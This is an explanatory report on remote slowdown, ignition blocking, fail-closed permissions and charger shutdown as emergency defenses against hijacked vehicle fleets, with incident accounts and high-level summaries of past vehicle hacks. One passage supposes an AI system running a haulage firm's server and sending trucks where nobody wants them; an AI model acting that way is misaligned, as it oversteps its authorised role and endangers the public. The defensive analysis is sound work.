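# Remote immobilization of vehicles and shutdown of charging networks as emergency defenses

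## Connected vehicles, the ways to stop them and the ways to hijack them

A connected vehicle is a car, van, bus or truck with its own data link, usually over a cellular network. Owners use the link to unlock or preheat their cars from an app, delivery firms use it to track their vans, and manufacturers use it to update software. On many vehicles, someone can also use it to cut engine power or block the next start remotely. Manufacturers offer this feature mainly as a remedy for theft. Many public chargers for electric vehicles also have a data link, through which a control center can switch them off.

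Together, these functions might allow someone with access to them to halt a whole fleet, for example if a hostile party took over several thousand vehicles and began using them as weapons or roadblocks. But anyone who takes over that many vehicles at once has almost certainly done it through the data link, and may also control the functions meant to stop them.

### The path of a command

A dispatcher at a car rental company who wants to keep a missing car from starting again logs in, finds the car on a map and clicks a button. Her request goes to the back-end server, the company's or manufacturer's computer that sends commands to vehicles. The server checks whether her account may give this order to this car. If so, it sends the order over the cellular network to the telematics unit, the modem and computer in the vehicle that exchange data with the outside. The Bureau of Industry and Security's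 *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), a US Commerce Department rule on connected vehicles, describes this unit as the primary interface between a vehicle's internal network and everything outside it. *Security Analysis of LTE Connectivity in Connected Cars* (2025) reports the same layout in Teslas, where the unit connects the car's internal network, the cellular network and Tesla's servers.

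The car's telematics unit sends the order over the internal network, typically a Controller Area Network (CAN) bus, a shared line on which the vehicle's computers exchange messages. A typical connected car has hundreds of these computers, called electronic control units (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits*). Some control the engine or motor, others the battery or the door locks. The unit responsible for starting the car receives the order and blocks the next start, and a confirmation is sent back to the dispatcher's screen. The account, server, network and receiving unit together form the command channel.

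Over-the-air software updates travel the same route as commands, from the server to the vehicle's telematics unit. An update can change which functions the vehicle has, whereas a command can only trigger functions that engineers have already built in. An attacker who can send updates can therefore do much more than one who can only send the commands available on the dispatcher's screen.

Much of the weakness in this path lies outside the car. Wang and colleagues collected 649 confirmed security flaws, most of them from eight competitions in which teams attacked 48 vehicles from 19 manufacturers. The server-side cloud platform accounted for 37.8% of the flaws and the infotainment system for another 32.0%. The most common type, at 36.4%, involved authorization, the check on who may issue which commands. Each competition lasted about fifteen days and the teams had no inside documentation, so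 the count may overrepresent flaws that outsiders can find quickly. But a group led by Srijita Basu in Gothenburg found a similar pattern in different data. According to Chip's *Najsłabszy punkt nowoczesnego auta. Nie znajduje się w samochodzie* (2026), the group examined 413 flaws from 2022 to 2024 and found that the share in apps, web services and cloud systems had nearly tripled in a decade. This is a problem for defenders because a stop command has to pass through those systems.

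### Three ways to stop vehicles from a distance

Remote immobilization is any command from a distance that stops a vehicle or keeps it from starting. A slowdown reduces engine or motor power in a moving vehicle while steering and brakes keep working. An ignition block prevents a vehicle's next start but doesn't stop it if it is already running.

Defenders can also have a cellular carrier, satellite company or cloud provider cut off the vehicles' communications, so that the hijacker's orders no longer arrive. A fail-closed device blocks the vehicle when the device loses contact or breaks, while a fail-open device lets the vehicle continue.

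Shutting down chargers is the slowest of the three methods. A charger takes instructions from its company's server, often in a shared language called the Open Charge Point Protocol (OCPP), and the server can order it to stop delivering power. Electric vehicles can still run until their batteries are empty, and diesel trucks are unaffected.

### Four kinds of hijack

In a stolen-login hijack, the attacker uses a valid account while the rightful owner still controls the server. Suppose an attacker tricks a bakery chain's night dispatcher into revealing her password, then blocks the ignition of all ninety delivery vans at four in the morning. The bakery loses a morning's trade, but its administrator can close the account and release the vans.

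Such hijacks can affect many more vehicles than a bakery owns. In early 2026 two security researchers, Shubham Shah and Sam Curry, found flaws in the login systems of two carmakers. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* reports that they could open and start any connected car from either maker across several regions. At least one of the companies still had full control of its server and closed the hole about two hours after the researchers reported it, according to El Balad's *اختراق السيارات برقم اللوحة فقط*.

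In a server hijack, the attacker controls the back-end server. For example, intruders might take over a carmaker's servers, lock out the staff and send commands to every car the company has sold in five years. Closing an account would no longer help, because the intruders would control which accounts exist. In 2017 a researcher did something close to this without malice, reaching the server behind Tesla's entire fleet and moving a car on the other side of the country, as Electrek's *Tesla exec tells Congress ‘no one has ever’ taken control* recounts.

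In an on-board hijack, the attacker's software runs inside the vehicle and no longer needs the server. For example, if an attacker sends a false update to a city's 600 electric buses overnight, the operator could regain control of its server by morning but find that the buses no longer respond to its commands.

An audit by the security company Kaspersky showed how one kind of hijack can lead to another. According to IT-Online's *Grand theft telematics* (2025), the auditors exploited a weakness in a contractor's public web service, obtained passwords, and used them to gain control of a manufacturer's telematics servers. There they found an update function that let them load altered software into the telematics unit, and from that unit they reached the engine and the transmission. By the time a defender responds to a stolen login, the attacker may therefore have already altered the software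 in the vehicles.

In an insider hijack, the attacker is whoever legitimately runs the server, whether a company, an employee or an AI system. For example, a haulage firm could let an AI system route its 400 trucks, and the system could start sending them where nobody at the firm wants them. Nobody would have broken in, and every log entry would look authorized.

The annex to UN Regulation No. 155, the cybersecurity rule under which authorities approve new vehicle types, has entries in the EUR-Lex text that correspond to each kind of threat, though it does not sort them this way. They include users who show a false identity to the manufacturer's server, intruders on that server, fabricated updates, malicious messages on the internal network, and staff who abuse their privileges. The annex also lists remote immobilizers and charging stations, which are used in two of the three defenses, among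 the things an attacker might manipulate.

### Which hijacks can drive a vehicle

With an ordinary connected car, a stolen login mostly lets an attacker do what the app or fleet screen allows, which is to lock, unlock, start, switch off or locate the car. Shah and Curry could do all of this but, as El Balad notes, had no access to steering, brakes or acceleration on the road. A server hijack gives the attacker the same functions for every vehicle at once, along with any that the company keeps for itself, such as an ignition block. An insider starts with the same access. Either can lock, start or disable a great many ordinary cars, but to drive them the attacker would normally have to install hostile software on them first. Cars that can park themselves on a remote command are an exception.

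Even on-board software does not always have access to the driving controls. In the best-known successful attack, the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek hacked a Jeep Cherokee in 2015. The CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015) reports that they disabled the transmission remotely and, at lower speeds, could kill the engine and engage or disable the brakes. They could turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse. Ten years later, the Kaspersky auditors could have forced gear shifts or shut off the engine of a moving car.

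Two demonstrations from 2026 gave researchers much less control. Australian researchers planted software in the infotainment system of a BYD Shark 6 pickup and could then track it and listen to the cabin, but according to Playtech's *BYD repară o vulnerabilitate după ce cercetătorii au „spart” un Shark 6*, they did not compromise the brakes. They needed physical access to break in and a wired connection to the CAN bus to operate the lights and wipers. A team in Budapest broke into a Volkswagen ID.4 over Bluetooth and controlled the heating, wipers and sunroof, according to Cybernews' *This Volkswagen EV was hacked to record its driver's conversation*.

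Much therefore depends on how well the manufacturer has isolated the driving computers from the vehicle's other computers, as the CERT Coordination Center recommended after the Jeep case. Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, told a Senate committee in 2026 that nobody can reach the driving controls from outside the vehicle and that nobody has ever taken control of a Tesla. Electrek objects that researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab gained control of a Model S's brakes from 12 miles away in 2016. Tesla fixed that flaw within ten days, and Electrek grants that the company's security has improved greatly since, so Moravy may be right about today's cars even if his claim about the past is wrong.

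None of these attacks would let an attacker drive a car across town, though Miller and Valasek could have caused a terrible crash with the Jeep. A driverless vehicle, by contrast, already contains software that steers, brakes and accelerates. It goes where the operator's server sends it, and there may be nobody aboard to hit the brake. An intruder or insider who controls that server can choose the destination without altering anything in the vehicle. An attacker who also alters the driving software gains more control. The Bureau of Industry and Security points out that an automated driving system communicates directly with the vehicle's control units, so a compromised system can affect nearly all of the vehicle's hardware and software. For example, a malicious update could open a door while the vehicle is moving.

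The control a stolen login gives over a driverless fleet depends on whose login it is. Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants who help when a vehicle's software cannot determine how to proceed. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that its assistants answer questions from the vehicle, that the driving system can reject their answers, and that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, about one for every 43. In The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), the company says that only a special response team in the United States can move a stopped vehicle. Tesla gives its assistants more control, telling Senator Edward J. Markey, whose office produced *Remote Back Seat Operators*, that they can take over a vehicle and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour.

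All seven companies that Markey questioned assured him that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office doubts this, with reason. Federal investigators found that a Waymo had passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. A thief with an assistant's login could probably cause illegal or dangerous maneuvers, though only in a few vehicles at a time. In the letter that opened his inquiry, quoted in MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026), Markey warned that hostile actors who took over an overseas assistance center might gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". Based on the companies' descriptions, that seems too strong for a captured assistance center but about right for a captured server. Dimauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026) puts the fleet at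 4,000 vehicles in October 2026, with 20,000 planned by the end of 2027.

### Who the hijacker might be

Criminals already attack connected vehicles. Rambler's *Кибератаки на автомобили россиян в 2025 году выросли* reports that an official at GLONASS, the Russian satellite navigation company, counted 430 attacks on modern cars in 2025, up 21% from the year before. He cited cases in which hackers broke into Li Auto owners' accounts and demanded a ransom for control of the cars, and others in which hackers tried to block commercial vehicles remotely. A disgruntled employee who already has access to a system can misuse it without breaking in.

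Concern about states hijacking vehicles rests more on law and opportunity than on incidents. The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted Chinese and Russian connectivity and driving systems because both governments can compel companies under their jurisdiction to cooperate with state security services. Either government could therefore order a manufacturer to use its insider access to hijack vehicles. One commenter called the threat hypothetical and argued that the companies have every incentive to avoid such a conflict. The Bureau conceded that many of the risks lie in the future, but answered that the strategic benefit of an attack might outweigh the drawbacks.

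The idea of an AI system hijacking vehicles itself is even more speculative, and the closest published discussion is mostly about people using AI. The *Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* report, summarized by the World Economic Forum (2018), discussed the hacking of self-driving cars to cause collisions and the particular danger of one AI system on a central server controlling many robots. A later RAND working paper described how adversaries with highly capable AI could turn a country's robots against it with a single software update or hack. But the paper is about robots in general and, according to The Sociable, does not mention AI systems going rogue on their own.

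There is one small piece of direct evidence on AI capability. Shah and Curry had an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, search one carmaker's systems, and it found an unprotected entry point that they then used. They chose the target and did the rest of the work themselves, which is far from an AI system seizing a fleet on its own initiative. In practice, defenders need to know what access the AI system has. If a company has put it in charge of the server, a takeover would be an insider hijack. If it breaks in from outside, it faces the same obstacles as a human intruder, though it may work faster and more patiently.

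### Four tests for a defense

One of the four tests for every measure against a hijacked fleet is how long the vehicles take to stop, which can be far longer than the command takes to arrive. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds between its vehicles and its US centers. A command to block the ignition might arrive just as fast but have no effect until the vehicle next switches off, which for a truck on a motorway could be hours later.

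The measure also reaches only part of the fleet. Some vehicles have no telematics unit, some are out of signal, and some connect to a different company's server. Even a connected vehicle can't necessarily be stopped remotely. All 48 vehicles in Wang and colleagues' competitions had a data connection, but only 34 came with a remote-control app.

An attacker may also be able to undo the measure. If a hijacker controls the same command channel as the defender, he can send the opposite order a moment later. To prevent this, the defender would need an independent channel for stopping vehicles, one that shares no account, server, network or software with the channel the attacker controls.

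The last test is harm to others, including passengers, drivers behind the stopped vehicles, ambulances caught in the resulting jam, and owners of unhijacked vehicles that the measure also stops. This test often conflicts with the demand for speed, because vehicles that halt within seconds stop wherever they are, including on level crossings and in tunnels.

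## Remote slowdown and ignition blocking by manufacturers

General Motors (GM) has been able to slow stolen cars remotely since its 2009 models. The function is part of OnStar, a subscription service whose call-center advisors can talk to the driver, locate the car and send it commands over the cellular network. GM designed the function and the whole procedure for using it around a single thief being followed by police.

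### From theft report to slowdown signal

OnStar's *Where Do You Think You’re Going, Car Thieves?* describes the steps for customers in the Gulf region whose cars are stolen. The owner first reports the theft to the police and gets a report number. An OnStar advisor must then confirm with the police that they are treating the car as stolen before doing anything more.

The advisor then locates the car by satellite and gives its position to the police. GM's *About OnStar Stolen Vehicle Assistance* explains that the owner isn't told the location, for their own safety. The advisor also sends the ignition block when the police instruct it. For the next 48 hours, the advisor updates the police on the car's location.

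OnStar slows a car only after a further request from the police, and an officer must be able to see the car. The advisor goes over the location and vehicle details with the officers and can flash the car's lights to show them which car is receiving the commands. If the officers confirm the flash and decide that the car can safely lose power there, the advisor sends the slowdown signal and tells them whether it worked. Once the police have recovered the car, they or the owner can have OnStar restore the ignition remotely. GM Canada's *About OnStar Stolen Vehicle Assistance* likewise leaves the decision on both commands to the police.

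PursuitResponse, a website on police pursuits, describes a case in which the process went smoothly. Thieves took a Buick LaCrosse in Rockford, Illinois, and drove it 20 miles north to Beloit, Wisconsin. OnStar gave the car's position to the county's emergency call center, and a dispatcher passed it to officers. When the officers reported that they were behind the car, an OnStar advisor slowed it. The slowdown was complete eight minutes after the dispatcher's first alert. The two suspects ran, and the police caught both.

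Those eight minutes don't include the theft report or the police confirmation. In the first carjacking that OnStar ended with a slowdown, in California in 2009, police recovered the Chevrolet Tahoe less than 16 minutes after the call to OnStar, according to Automotive Fleet's *Five Years Later, OnStar Slows Down Car Thieves* (2013). The signal probably takes a few seconds in either case, and people spend the rest of the time finding the car and talking to each other.

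### What still works in the slowed car

A remotely slowed car drops to idle speed, according to GM's *Stay ahead of vehicle theft this summer with simple steps and OnStar* (2026). In *OnStar to Stop Cars Remotely*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2007) quotes OnStar's president, Chet Huber, as saying that the thief loses horsepower but everything else in the vehicle works, including the steering and brakes.

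In many cars, leaving the engine idling keeps the brakes and steering easy to operate because the engine supplies their power assistance. If the engine died at 70 miles an hour, the driver could still brake and steer but would need much more force to press the pedal and turn the wheel.

GM says in its 2026 statement that a slowdown ends at idle speed, but in its support material that it ends in a full stop. At idle, a car with an automatic gearbox creeps forward until someone brakes. A thief surrounded by police will usually brake, so the difference hardly matters for GM's purposes. It could matter with a hijacked driverless vehicle, because the hijacker has no reason to brake. A slowdown also does not affect the steering, so the hijacker can still steer the vehicle as it loses speed.

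Slowing a car also does not disarm or restrain the driver. In Shreveport, Louisiana, a man robbed a pickup's owner at gunpoint and refused to stop for the police. After OnStar slowed the truck, according to Automotive Fleet, he pointed the gun at himself, and negotiators talked to him for hours through the truck's hands-free system before he surrendered.

### Moving vehicles and parked ones

An ignition block takes effect only at the next start, so a hijacker who is already driving a vehicle can avoid it by keeping the vehicle running until the fuel or battery runs out. This weakness matters less for ordinary cars, because most of them are parked at any given moment, and a block that arrives while a car is switched off prevents it from starting.

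GM also offers business customers a function called Drive Block, which lets a fleet manager disable a vehicle directly from the company's fleet software. GM presents it as a way to block unauthorized use and does not claim that it slows a vehicle on the road. Because it requires no advisor or police confirmation, it should be much quicker to use than the procedure for stolen cars, both for the fleet manager and for a thief who has the manager's password.

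Other manufacturers sell some of the same functions. Hyundai has offered both a slowdown and an ignition block through its Bluelink service in the United States, and Ford has sold an ignition block for some of its trucks. In a report on a symposium where OnStar and GM presented, the Illinois Attorney General's office described satellite tracking and remote slowdown as standard in most new vehicles. That is believable for tracking but seems overstated for slowdown, since GM itself limits the function to customers with an eligible plan.

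Some lenders who finance cars for people with poor credit require a starter-interrupt device, their version of the ignition block, as a condition of the loan. An installer wires a small box, with its own modem and satellite receiver, into the circuit that feeds the starter motor. If the borrower misses a payment, the lender sends a command through the device company's server and a relay in the box opens the circuit, so the engine won't start the next time the driver turns the key. A running engine doesn't need its starter motor, so a correctly installed device can't stop a car in motion.

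These boxes work in old cars that left the factory without a data link, so they extend remote immobilization to vehicles that manufacturers can't reach themselves. They also add another set of logins that can be stolen or misused. In 2010, a former dealership employee in Austin used one such system to disable customers' cars. Some of the boxes lock the car when they lose contact with the server.

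Even a block that takes effect only at the next start can do harm if it reaches the wrong vehicle. A woman commenting under Schneier's post described a rental car in Salt Lake City that would not start one morning. The company's agent guessed that someone had switched it off remotely and did something at her computer, after which the car started. This happened twice more within a day. The woman and her husband gave up the car because they did not want to be stranded in the desert in 100-degree heat. This is one customer's account of an unexplained fault, but an emergency block on thousands of cars would leave many people in her position.

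### The rule against immobilizing a running vehicle

Many countries forbid an immobilizer to engage while the ignition key is in the engine-running position. The rule is in UN Regulation No. 162, in force since September 2021, which defines an immobilizer as a device intended to prevent a vehicle from driving away normally under its own power. PSQCA's *Uniform Technical Prescriptions Concerning Approval of Immobilizers* (2022), a draft standard from Pakistan's standards authority, reproduces the regulation. The exceptions, for ambulances, fire engines and police vehicles and for engines that also power machinery mounted on the vehicle, apply only while the vehicle is stationary with its parking brake on.

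An immobilizer also must not apply the brakes, and it must not impair the safe operation of the vehicle even when it malfunctions. The older Regulation No. 116, available on EUR-Lex, contains the same rules. The UN later split No. 162 off from it.

It is less clear whether these rules prohibit a slowdown, because the regulation's specifications don't mention a remote command that reduces power on the road. An approval authority could argue that a car held at idle speed meets the regulation's definition of the blocking state, since it can't be driven normally under its own power. A manufacturer could answer that a slowdown is a function of the engine's control software, unrelated to preventing a car from driving away. The manufacturer's reading seems slightly closer to the wording and the authority's slightly closer to the purpose, since the drafters plainly did not want an anti-theft device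 to take control of a moving car away from its driver.

The regulation applies to passenger cars and light vans, with a limit of 2 tonnes, and covers other vehicles only at the manufacturer's request. It therefore mostly excludes heavy trucks and buses, which would do the most damage in a hijacker's hands. GlobalAutoRegs, an online register of vehicle rules, listed 59 parties that applied the regulation in March 2025. The United States, where GM developed its slowdown, is not one of them.

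A rule based on the ignition key's position also fits badly with a vehicle that has no key or driver. In April 2026 the Netherlands proposed adapting Regulation No. 162 to automated vehicles, including those without manual controls. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the proposal specifies how the immobilizer in such a vehicle engages and exempts remote-controlled parking and maneuvering. The final wording could affect whether manufacturers may build a remote immobilizer that works on a robotaxi between stops.

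### How often OnStar slows a car

By October 2013, OnStar had slowed nearly 250 stolen vehicles in five years and was slowing five to seven a month, according to Automotive Fleet. Schmitz, in *OnStar Celebrates Five Years of Stolen Vehicle Slowdowns*, gives the same figures and attributes them to GM, so both reports rely on one company's count. OnStar had located more than 59,000 stolen vehicles since 1996, an average of nearly 290 a month, so very few of those cases can have ended in a slowdown.

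Theft figures are now much higher. In July 2026 GM reported an average of 1,500 stolen-vehicle requests a month in North America. It did not report how many led to a slowdown, and there appears to be no published count more recent than the one from 2013.

These numbers measure demand for slowdowns, not how many vehicles OnStar could slow if it had to. OnStar slowed a car only after a subscriber had noticed the theft, police had confirmed it, and an officer had caught up with the car and asked for help. In 2013 this happened about six times in a typical month. The server might have been able to send the same signal to thousands of cars in an hour, but nobody had a reason to use it that way.

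### Slowing 10,000 vehicles

If defenders had to slow 10,000 vehicles by OnStar's procedure, and each one took five minutes of an advisor's time, 100 trained advisors working on nothing else would need 500 minutes, or about 8.3 hours. The average vehicle would stay at full power for more than four hours, and some of the last ones would run out of fuel before an advisor got to them.

Both assumptions are generous. The Beloit slowdown took eight minutes in favorable conditions, and at that rate the job would take 13.3 hours. The California carjacking took 16 minutes, which would raise the total to almost 27 hours. With 1,500 requests a month, or about two an hour, GM also has little reason to keep 100 advisors on shift who have the special training it gives for these cases.

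Police officers would run short even sooner. The procedure requires an officer within sight of every vehicle, so 100 advisors working in parallel would need 100 patrols, and each patrol would have to find and catch up with a new vehicle every five minutes for a whole working day. No police force could confirm 10,000 thefts one at a time either.

A server has no such limits. A script sending ten commands a second would get through 10,000 vehicles in about 17 minutes, and at 100 a second it would take less than two. Some vehicles would have no signal and get the command later, but most would start to slow almost at once.

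Most of the time in OnStar's procedure goes into safety checks. The advisor confirms that it is the right car, and the officer confirms that the car can lose power without causing a crash. A script that finishes in two minutes skips both checks, so it slows cars in tunnels as well as cars on empty roads.

Engineers could automate some of the checks. Another reader of Schneier's post suggested in 2007 that the system compare the police car's position with the target's and refuse the command if the two were far apart. Similarly, a server could delay the slowdown of any vehicle in a tunnel or on a level crossing until it had left. But the server would rely on positions the vehicles report, which the attacker could falsify in an on-board hijack.

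Defenders would probably do better to send the ignition block to every vehicle on the list at once, since it can't cut power to a vehicle that is being driven. This would keep parked vehicles parked, and the advisors and patrols could then concentrate on slowing the vehicles doing the most damage. If one vehicle in fifty needed a slowdown, the 100 advisors would have 200 cases between them and could finish in ten minutes, provided there was a police car near each of those vehicles.

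To slow or block many vehicles at once in an emergency, a manufacturer would need to have built and tested a bulk command beforehand and settled who may order it. Under OnStar's rules, the police decide for a single stolen car, but the rules don't cover who would decide for a whole model range, most of whose owners would not have reported a theft.

### Vehicles the command doesn't reach

A bulk command would still miss part of the fleet. In 2013 OnStar offered the slowdown on most GM vehicles from the 2009 model year onward in the United States, Canada, China and Mexico. Older cars can't carry out the command, and GM can't send it to other companies' cars.

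Many owners of suitable cars don't subscribe. GM includes stolen-vehicle assistance in only some of its OnStar plans, and the eight years of basic connectivity that have come with new GM cars since the 2025 model year don't cover it. Some subscribers may also have opted out of the function, which Huber said in 2007 they could do if they disliked the idea of police slowing their cars. But if the modem in such a car still has a connection, the obstacle may be only a setting on GM's server, which the company could perhaps override in an emergency.

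The large American carriers shut down their 3G networks in 2022, so manufacturers can't send commands to cars that connect only to 3G or older networks, even if their owners pay for a connection. GM can probably no longer reach some of the first cars it was able to slow remotely.

Other gaps are temporary. OnStar warns that hills, tall buildings, tunnels, bad weather and phone network congestion can interfere with the service. PursuitResponse notes that the vehicle also needs a working electrical system, including the battery. A car in an underground garage may miss the command, which does no harm while it stays there. To stop it from driving away later, the server would have to repeat the command until the car acknowledged it. Congestion is more worrying because it is likely to be worst during an emergency, when many people in the affected city are trying to call.

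People can also cut a car off deliberately. OnStar lists jamming and altered equipment among the things that can defeat its service, and a car can't be reached while its antenna is removed. Schneier's readers raised jamming and cutting the unit's power on the day he published his post. A thief has to do this car by car, but an attacker whose software is already inside the vehicles might be able to make every telematics unit in the fleet ignore the command.

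These losses compound. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of a mixed fleet has the function, 80% of those vehicles have a modem on a live network, and 90% of those have a signal when the command goes out. The command then reaches about 58% of the fleet. The vehicles it misses would include the oldest trucks and any that the hijacker had disconnected.

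## Vehicles that stop when they lose contact with a server

A stop command has no effect on a vehicle that never receives it. A fail-closed device avoids this problem by letting the vehicle run only while messages from a server keep arriving. Defenders could therefore halt a fleet by stopping the messages. The device would also stop a truck in a dead zone or a van whose antenna a thief has removed.

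Most cars today are fail-open, meaning they still run when they lose contact with a server. For example, people could still drive the cars that lost their remote functions in the American 3G shutdown. Owners want this, but it also lets a thief escape the manufacturer's commands by jamming the signal. Jamming would eventually disable a car that had a fail-closed device.

### Permissions that expire

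The server can send the vehicle a permission to run for a fixed period, digitally signed to prevent forgery. The vehicle fetches a new permission well before the old one expires, without the driver noticing. If it loses contact, it keeps running until its current permission expires. This is more practical than blocking the vehicle as soon as the signal drops, which would stop cars in long tunnels.

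How long a vehicle keeps running after it loses contact depends on when it last renewed its permission. Suppose each permission lasts for a time T and the vehicle renews it every r, where r is shorter than T. The vehicle will then keep running for between T − r and T. It has the full T left if it loses contact just after a renewal, and T − r if it loses contact just before the next one.

With T = 24 hours and r = 1 hour, vehicles run for 23 to 24 hours after contact ends. With T = 15 minutes and r = 5 minutes, they run for 10 to 15 minutes, enough for a van to travel 5 to 7.5 miles at 30 miles an hour.

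With the 15-minute permission, every vehicle in a fleet of 10,000 would stop within 15 minutes, including those with no signal. A script sending ten commands a second would take slightly longer. With the 24-hour permission, stopping the whole fleet would take up to 24 hours, compared with 8.3 hours for 100 OnStar advisors.

These figures assume that a moving vehicle stops when its permission expires. UN Regulation No. 162 bans immobilizing a running vehicle, so in countries that apply it, an expired permission could probably only prevent an ordinary car from starting again. A driverless vehicle could instead use its driving software to pull over and park when its permission expired.

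### The cost of a short permission

An outage shorter than T − r stops no vehicles, because every vehicle's permission is still valid when contact returns. A fleet with 24-hour permissions could keep driving through an outage of almost 23 hours, but a fleet with 15-minute permissions could tolerate only 10 minutes. A 12-minute outage would stop about 40% of the second fleet, and a 15-minute outage would stop all of it.

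Individual vehicles lose contact far more often than whole fleets do. With a 15-minute permission, a car parked in an underground garage without a signal would fail to start after a short shopping trip, and its owner would have to push it to a place with a signal to get a new permission. Even a 24-hour permission would strand a car left there for the weekend. The manufacturer could add a manual override, such as a code the owner types in, but anyone who obtained the codes could use it too.

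A company might try to combine the benefits of long and short permissions by issuing 24-hour permissions in normal times and 15-minute ones during an alert. Vehicles still in contact would switch to the shorter permission at their next renewal, within the hour. But vehicles out of contact, which an ordinary stop command can't reach either, would keep their 24-hour permissions and could run for most of a day.

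### When the attacker issues the permissions

Expiring permissions work best against hijackers who use a stolen login, because the rightful owner can stop renewing the affected vehicles' permissions, even for vehicles that are out of signal.

An attacker who hijacks the server, or an insider who runs it, can keep renewing the permissions so that the vehicles never stop. Either could also issue permissions that last for years, unless the vehicles reject any that exceed a set maximum length. With such a limit, defenders who managed to take the server offline would only have to wait for the last permissions to expire.

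In an on-board hijack, the attacker's software might ignore the expiry time or set the vehicle's clock back. To prevent this, the manufacturer would have to put the check in a separate component that the hostile software can't alter.

A fail-closed design also lets an attacker who controls the server stop the entire fleet by withholding renewals. An attacker who can't break in may still be able to overload the server with traffic until genuine renewals no longer get through. Fail-open vehicles would keep driving during such an attack. A manufacturer that adopts fail-closed permissions to contain a hijack that may never happen also makes its fleet more vulnerable to ordinary server outages, which are common.

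### Eight days without calibrations

An outage of this kind in March 2026 left American drivers unable to start their cars. Intoxalock, a company in Iowa, makes breath-test locks that prevent a car from starting if the driver has been drinking. Many people whose licenses were suspended for drunk driving must install one to get their license back. The breath test doesn't need a connection, but a service center has to calibrate the lock every few weeks or months, which requires the company's servers. If the driver misses the calibration date, the car won't start.

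Intoxalock suffered a cyberattack on March 14 and could not resume calibrations until March 22, according to its status page (Intoxalock, 2026). Connecticut Public's *CT drivers caught up in cyberattack on breathalyzer company* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its systems as a precaution, while 97X's *Intoxalock resumes calibrations, installations after cyberattack* quotes the company as telling a television station that hackers were overloading its servers. Both accounts may be true. Either way, cars stopped because drivers couldn't renew their calibrations, and there is no sign that anyone sent the locks a command.

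The 150,000 drivers often mentioned in news reports are the people who use Intoxalock's devices daily, and most of them could still drive, according to Slashdot's *Cyberattack on a Car Breathalyzer Firm Leaves Drivers Stuck* (2026), which quotes Wired. In *Cyberattack on Vehicle Breathalyzer System Leaves Drivers Stranded Across the U.S*, a company spokesperson told Landes that the outage affected only customers who were due for a calibration or whose device had locked them out, for example after a failed breath test. She said that these customers were not the majority but did not give a number.

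On March 21 the company told Connecticut Public that 7–10% of its roughly 6,000 customers in Connecticut, or 420 to 600 people, would have needed a calibration in the week since the disruption began. The estimate seems low, because some drivers in the state must calibrate every 25 to 30 days, and if every customer were on that schedule, about a quarter would have come due that week. Many customers there may have longer intervals, since Landes gives a range of 30 to 120 days nationwide.

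If the Connecticut share held for all 150,000 users, between 10,500 and 15,000 would have come due. This is a rough guess, because the intervals differ between states and some of these drivers got an extension before they were locked out. But it fits Semafor's *Breathalyzer cyberattack blocks US drivers* (2026), which reported that "thousands" were unable to drive.

Some permissions lasting at least 25 days ran out during an eight-day outage because drivers usually renew them only when they are about to expire. This makes r nearly as long as T, so T − r is close to zero, and some drivers were due on the first day of the outage. If the locks had allowed 30 days and everyone had calibrated every 20, each driver would have had at least 10 days left when the outage began, and nobody would have missed a calibration date.

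Drivers couldn't fix the problem themselves, but from March 18 service centers could give a device a 10-day extension. Intoxalock had first written a new app for its calibration equipment and consulted state regulators. A driver whose car was already locked had to have it towed to a center, and the company promised to reimburse the cost. Some states were excluded from the extension; published lists of them differ, but all include Washington. An auto shop in Maine had a parking lot full of cars that wouldn't start for at least a week, according to Security Boulevard's *Intoxalock Vehicle Breathalyzers Downed by Cyberattack, Leave Drivers Stranded*.

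### Two failures in Russia

On Monday, January 26, 2026, a cyberattack took down the servers of Delta, a Russian company that sells alarm systems for homes, businesses and vehicles. Car owners couldn't unlock their cars or silence their alarms, and some couldn't start their engines, according to *Cyberattack cripples cars across Russia* (Cimpanu, 2026). The company blamed an unnamed "hostile foreign state". Its website and phone lines were still down the next day.

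The number of cars affected is unknown. The Record's *Russian security systems firm Delta hit by cyberattack, services disrupted* mentions tens of thousands of customers, but that figure seems to include people who only have a home alarm. Neither The Record nor Cimpanu describes a workaround. With its phones down, Delta communicated with customers through its page on VKontakte, a Russian social network.

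The most alarming reports were that engines shut down while cars were moving. The Record could not verify these reports, which it attributes to the newspaper Kommersant, which got them from users. If they are true, a lost connection may not be the whole explanation. Cimpanu notes that it was unclear whether the attackers had only flooded the servers or had done something much worse, such as wiping them. Attackers who got inside the servers could also have sent commands to the cars. Some of the other failures may not have come from a fail-closed design either. If an app's unlock button works through a server, it stops working when the server does, even if the car itself hasn't reacted to the loss of contact.

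The cause of the other Russian failure is even less certain. From November 28, 2025, workshops received a wave of requests from Porsche owners whose cars wouldn't start. Red Hot Cyber's *Porsche Russia Alarm Issues Spark Widespread Vehicle Immobilization* (2025) adds that some cars started and then stalled immediately. The problem appeared to be in the Vehicle Tracking System, a factory-installed anti-theft module with a satellite link. According to ThaiCERT's *Porsche outage in Russia highlights security risks in connected vehicles* (2025), the car could immobilize itself when the module lost its connection.

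The failure affected hundreds of cars. Some owners got theirs running by rebooting or disabling the module, and others by disconnecting the battery for up to ten hours, according to *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars After System Failure*, a report in The Moscow Times. Rolf, Russia's largest dealership group, reset or removed the modules for its customers. Service does not seem to have returned at any single moment, and specialists were still looking for the cause in early December.

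A Rolf representative said that someone might have shut the cars down deliberately, but The Moscow Times notes that no evidence of this has emerged. Porsche denied responsibility. It told a German car magazine that the Russian cars had a country-specific version of the system and that other markets were unaffected, according to heise online's *Porsche in Russia*. The company had stopped deliveries to Russia in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine, which makes the suspicion understandable but isn't evidence of a deliberate shutdown.

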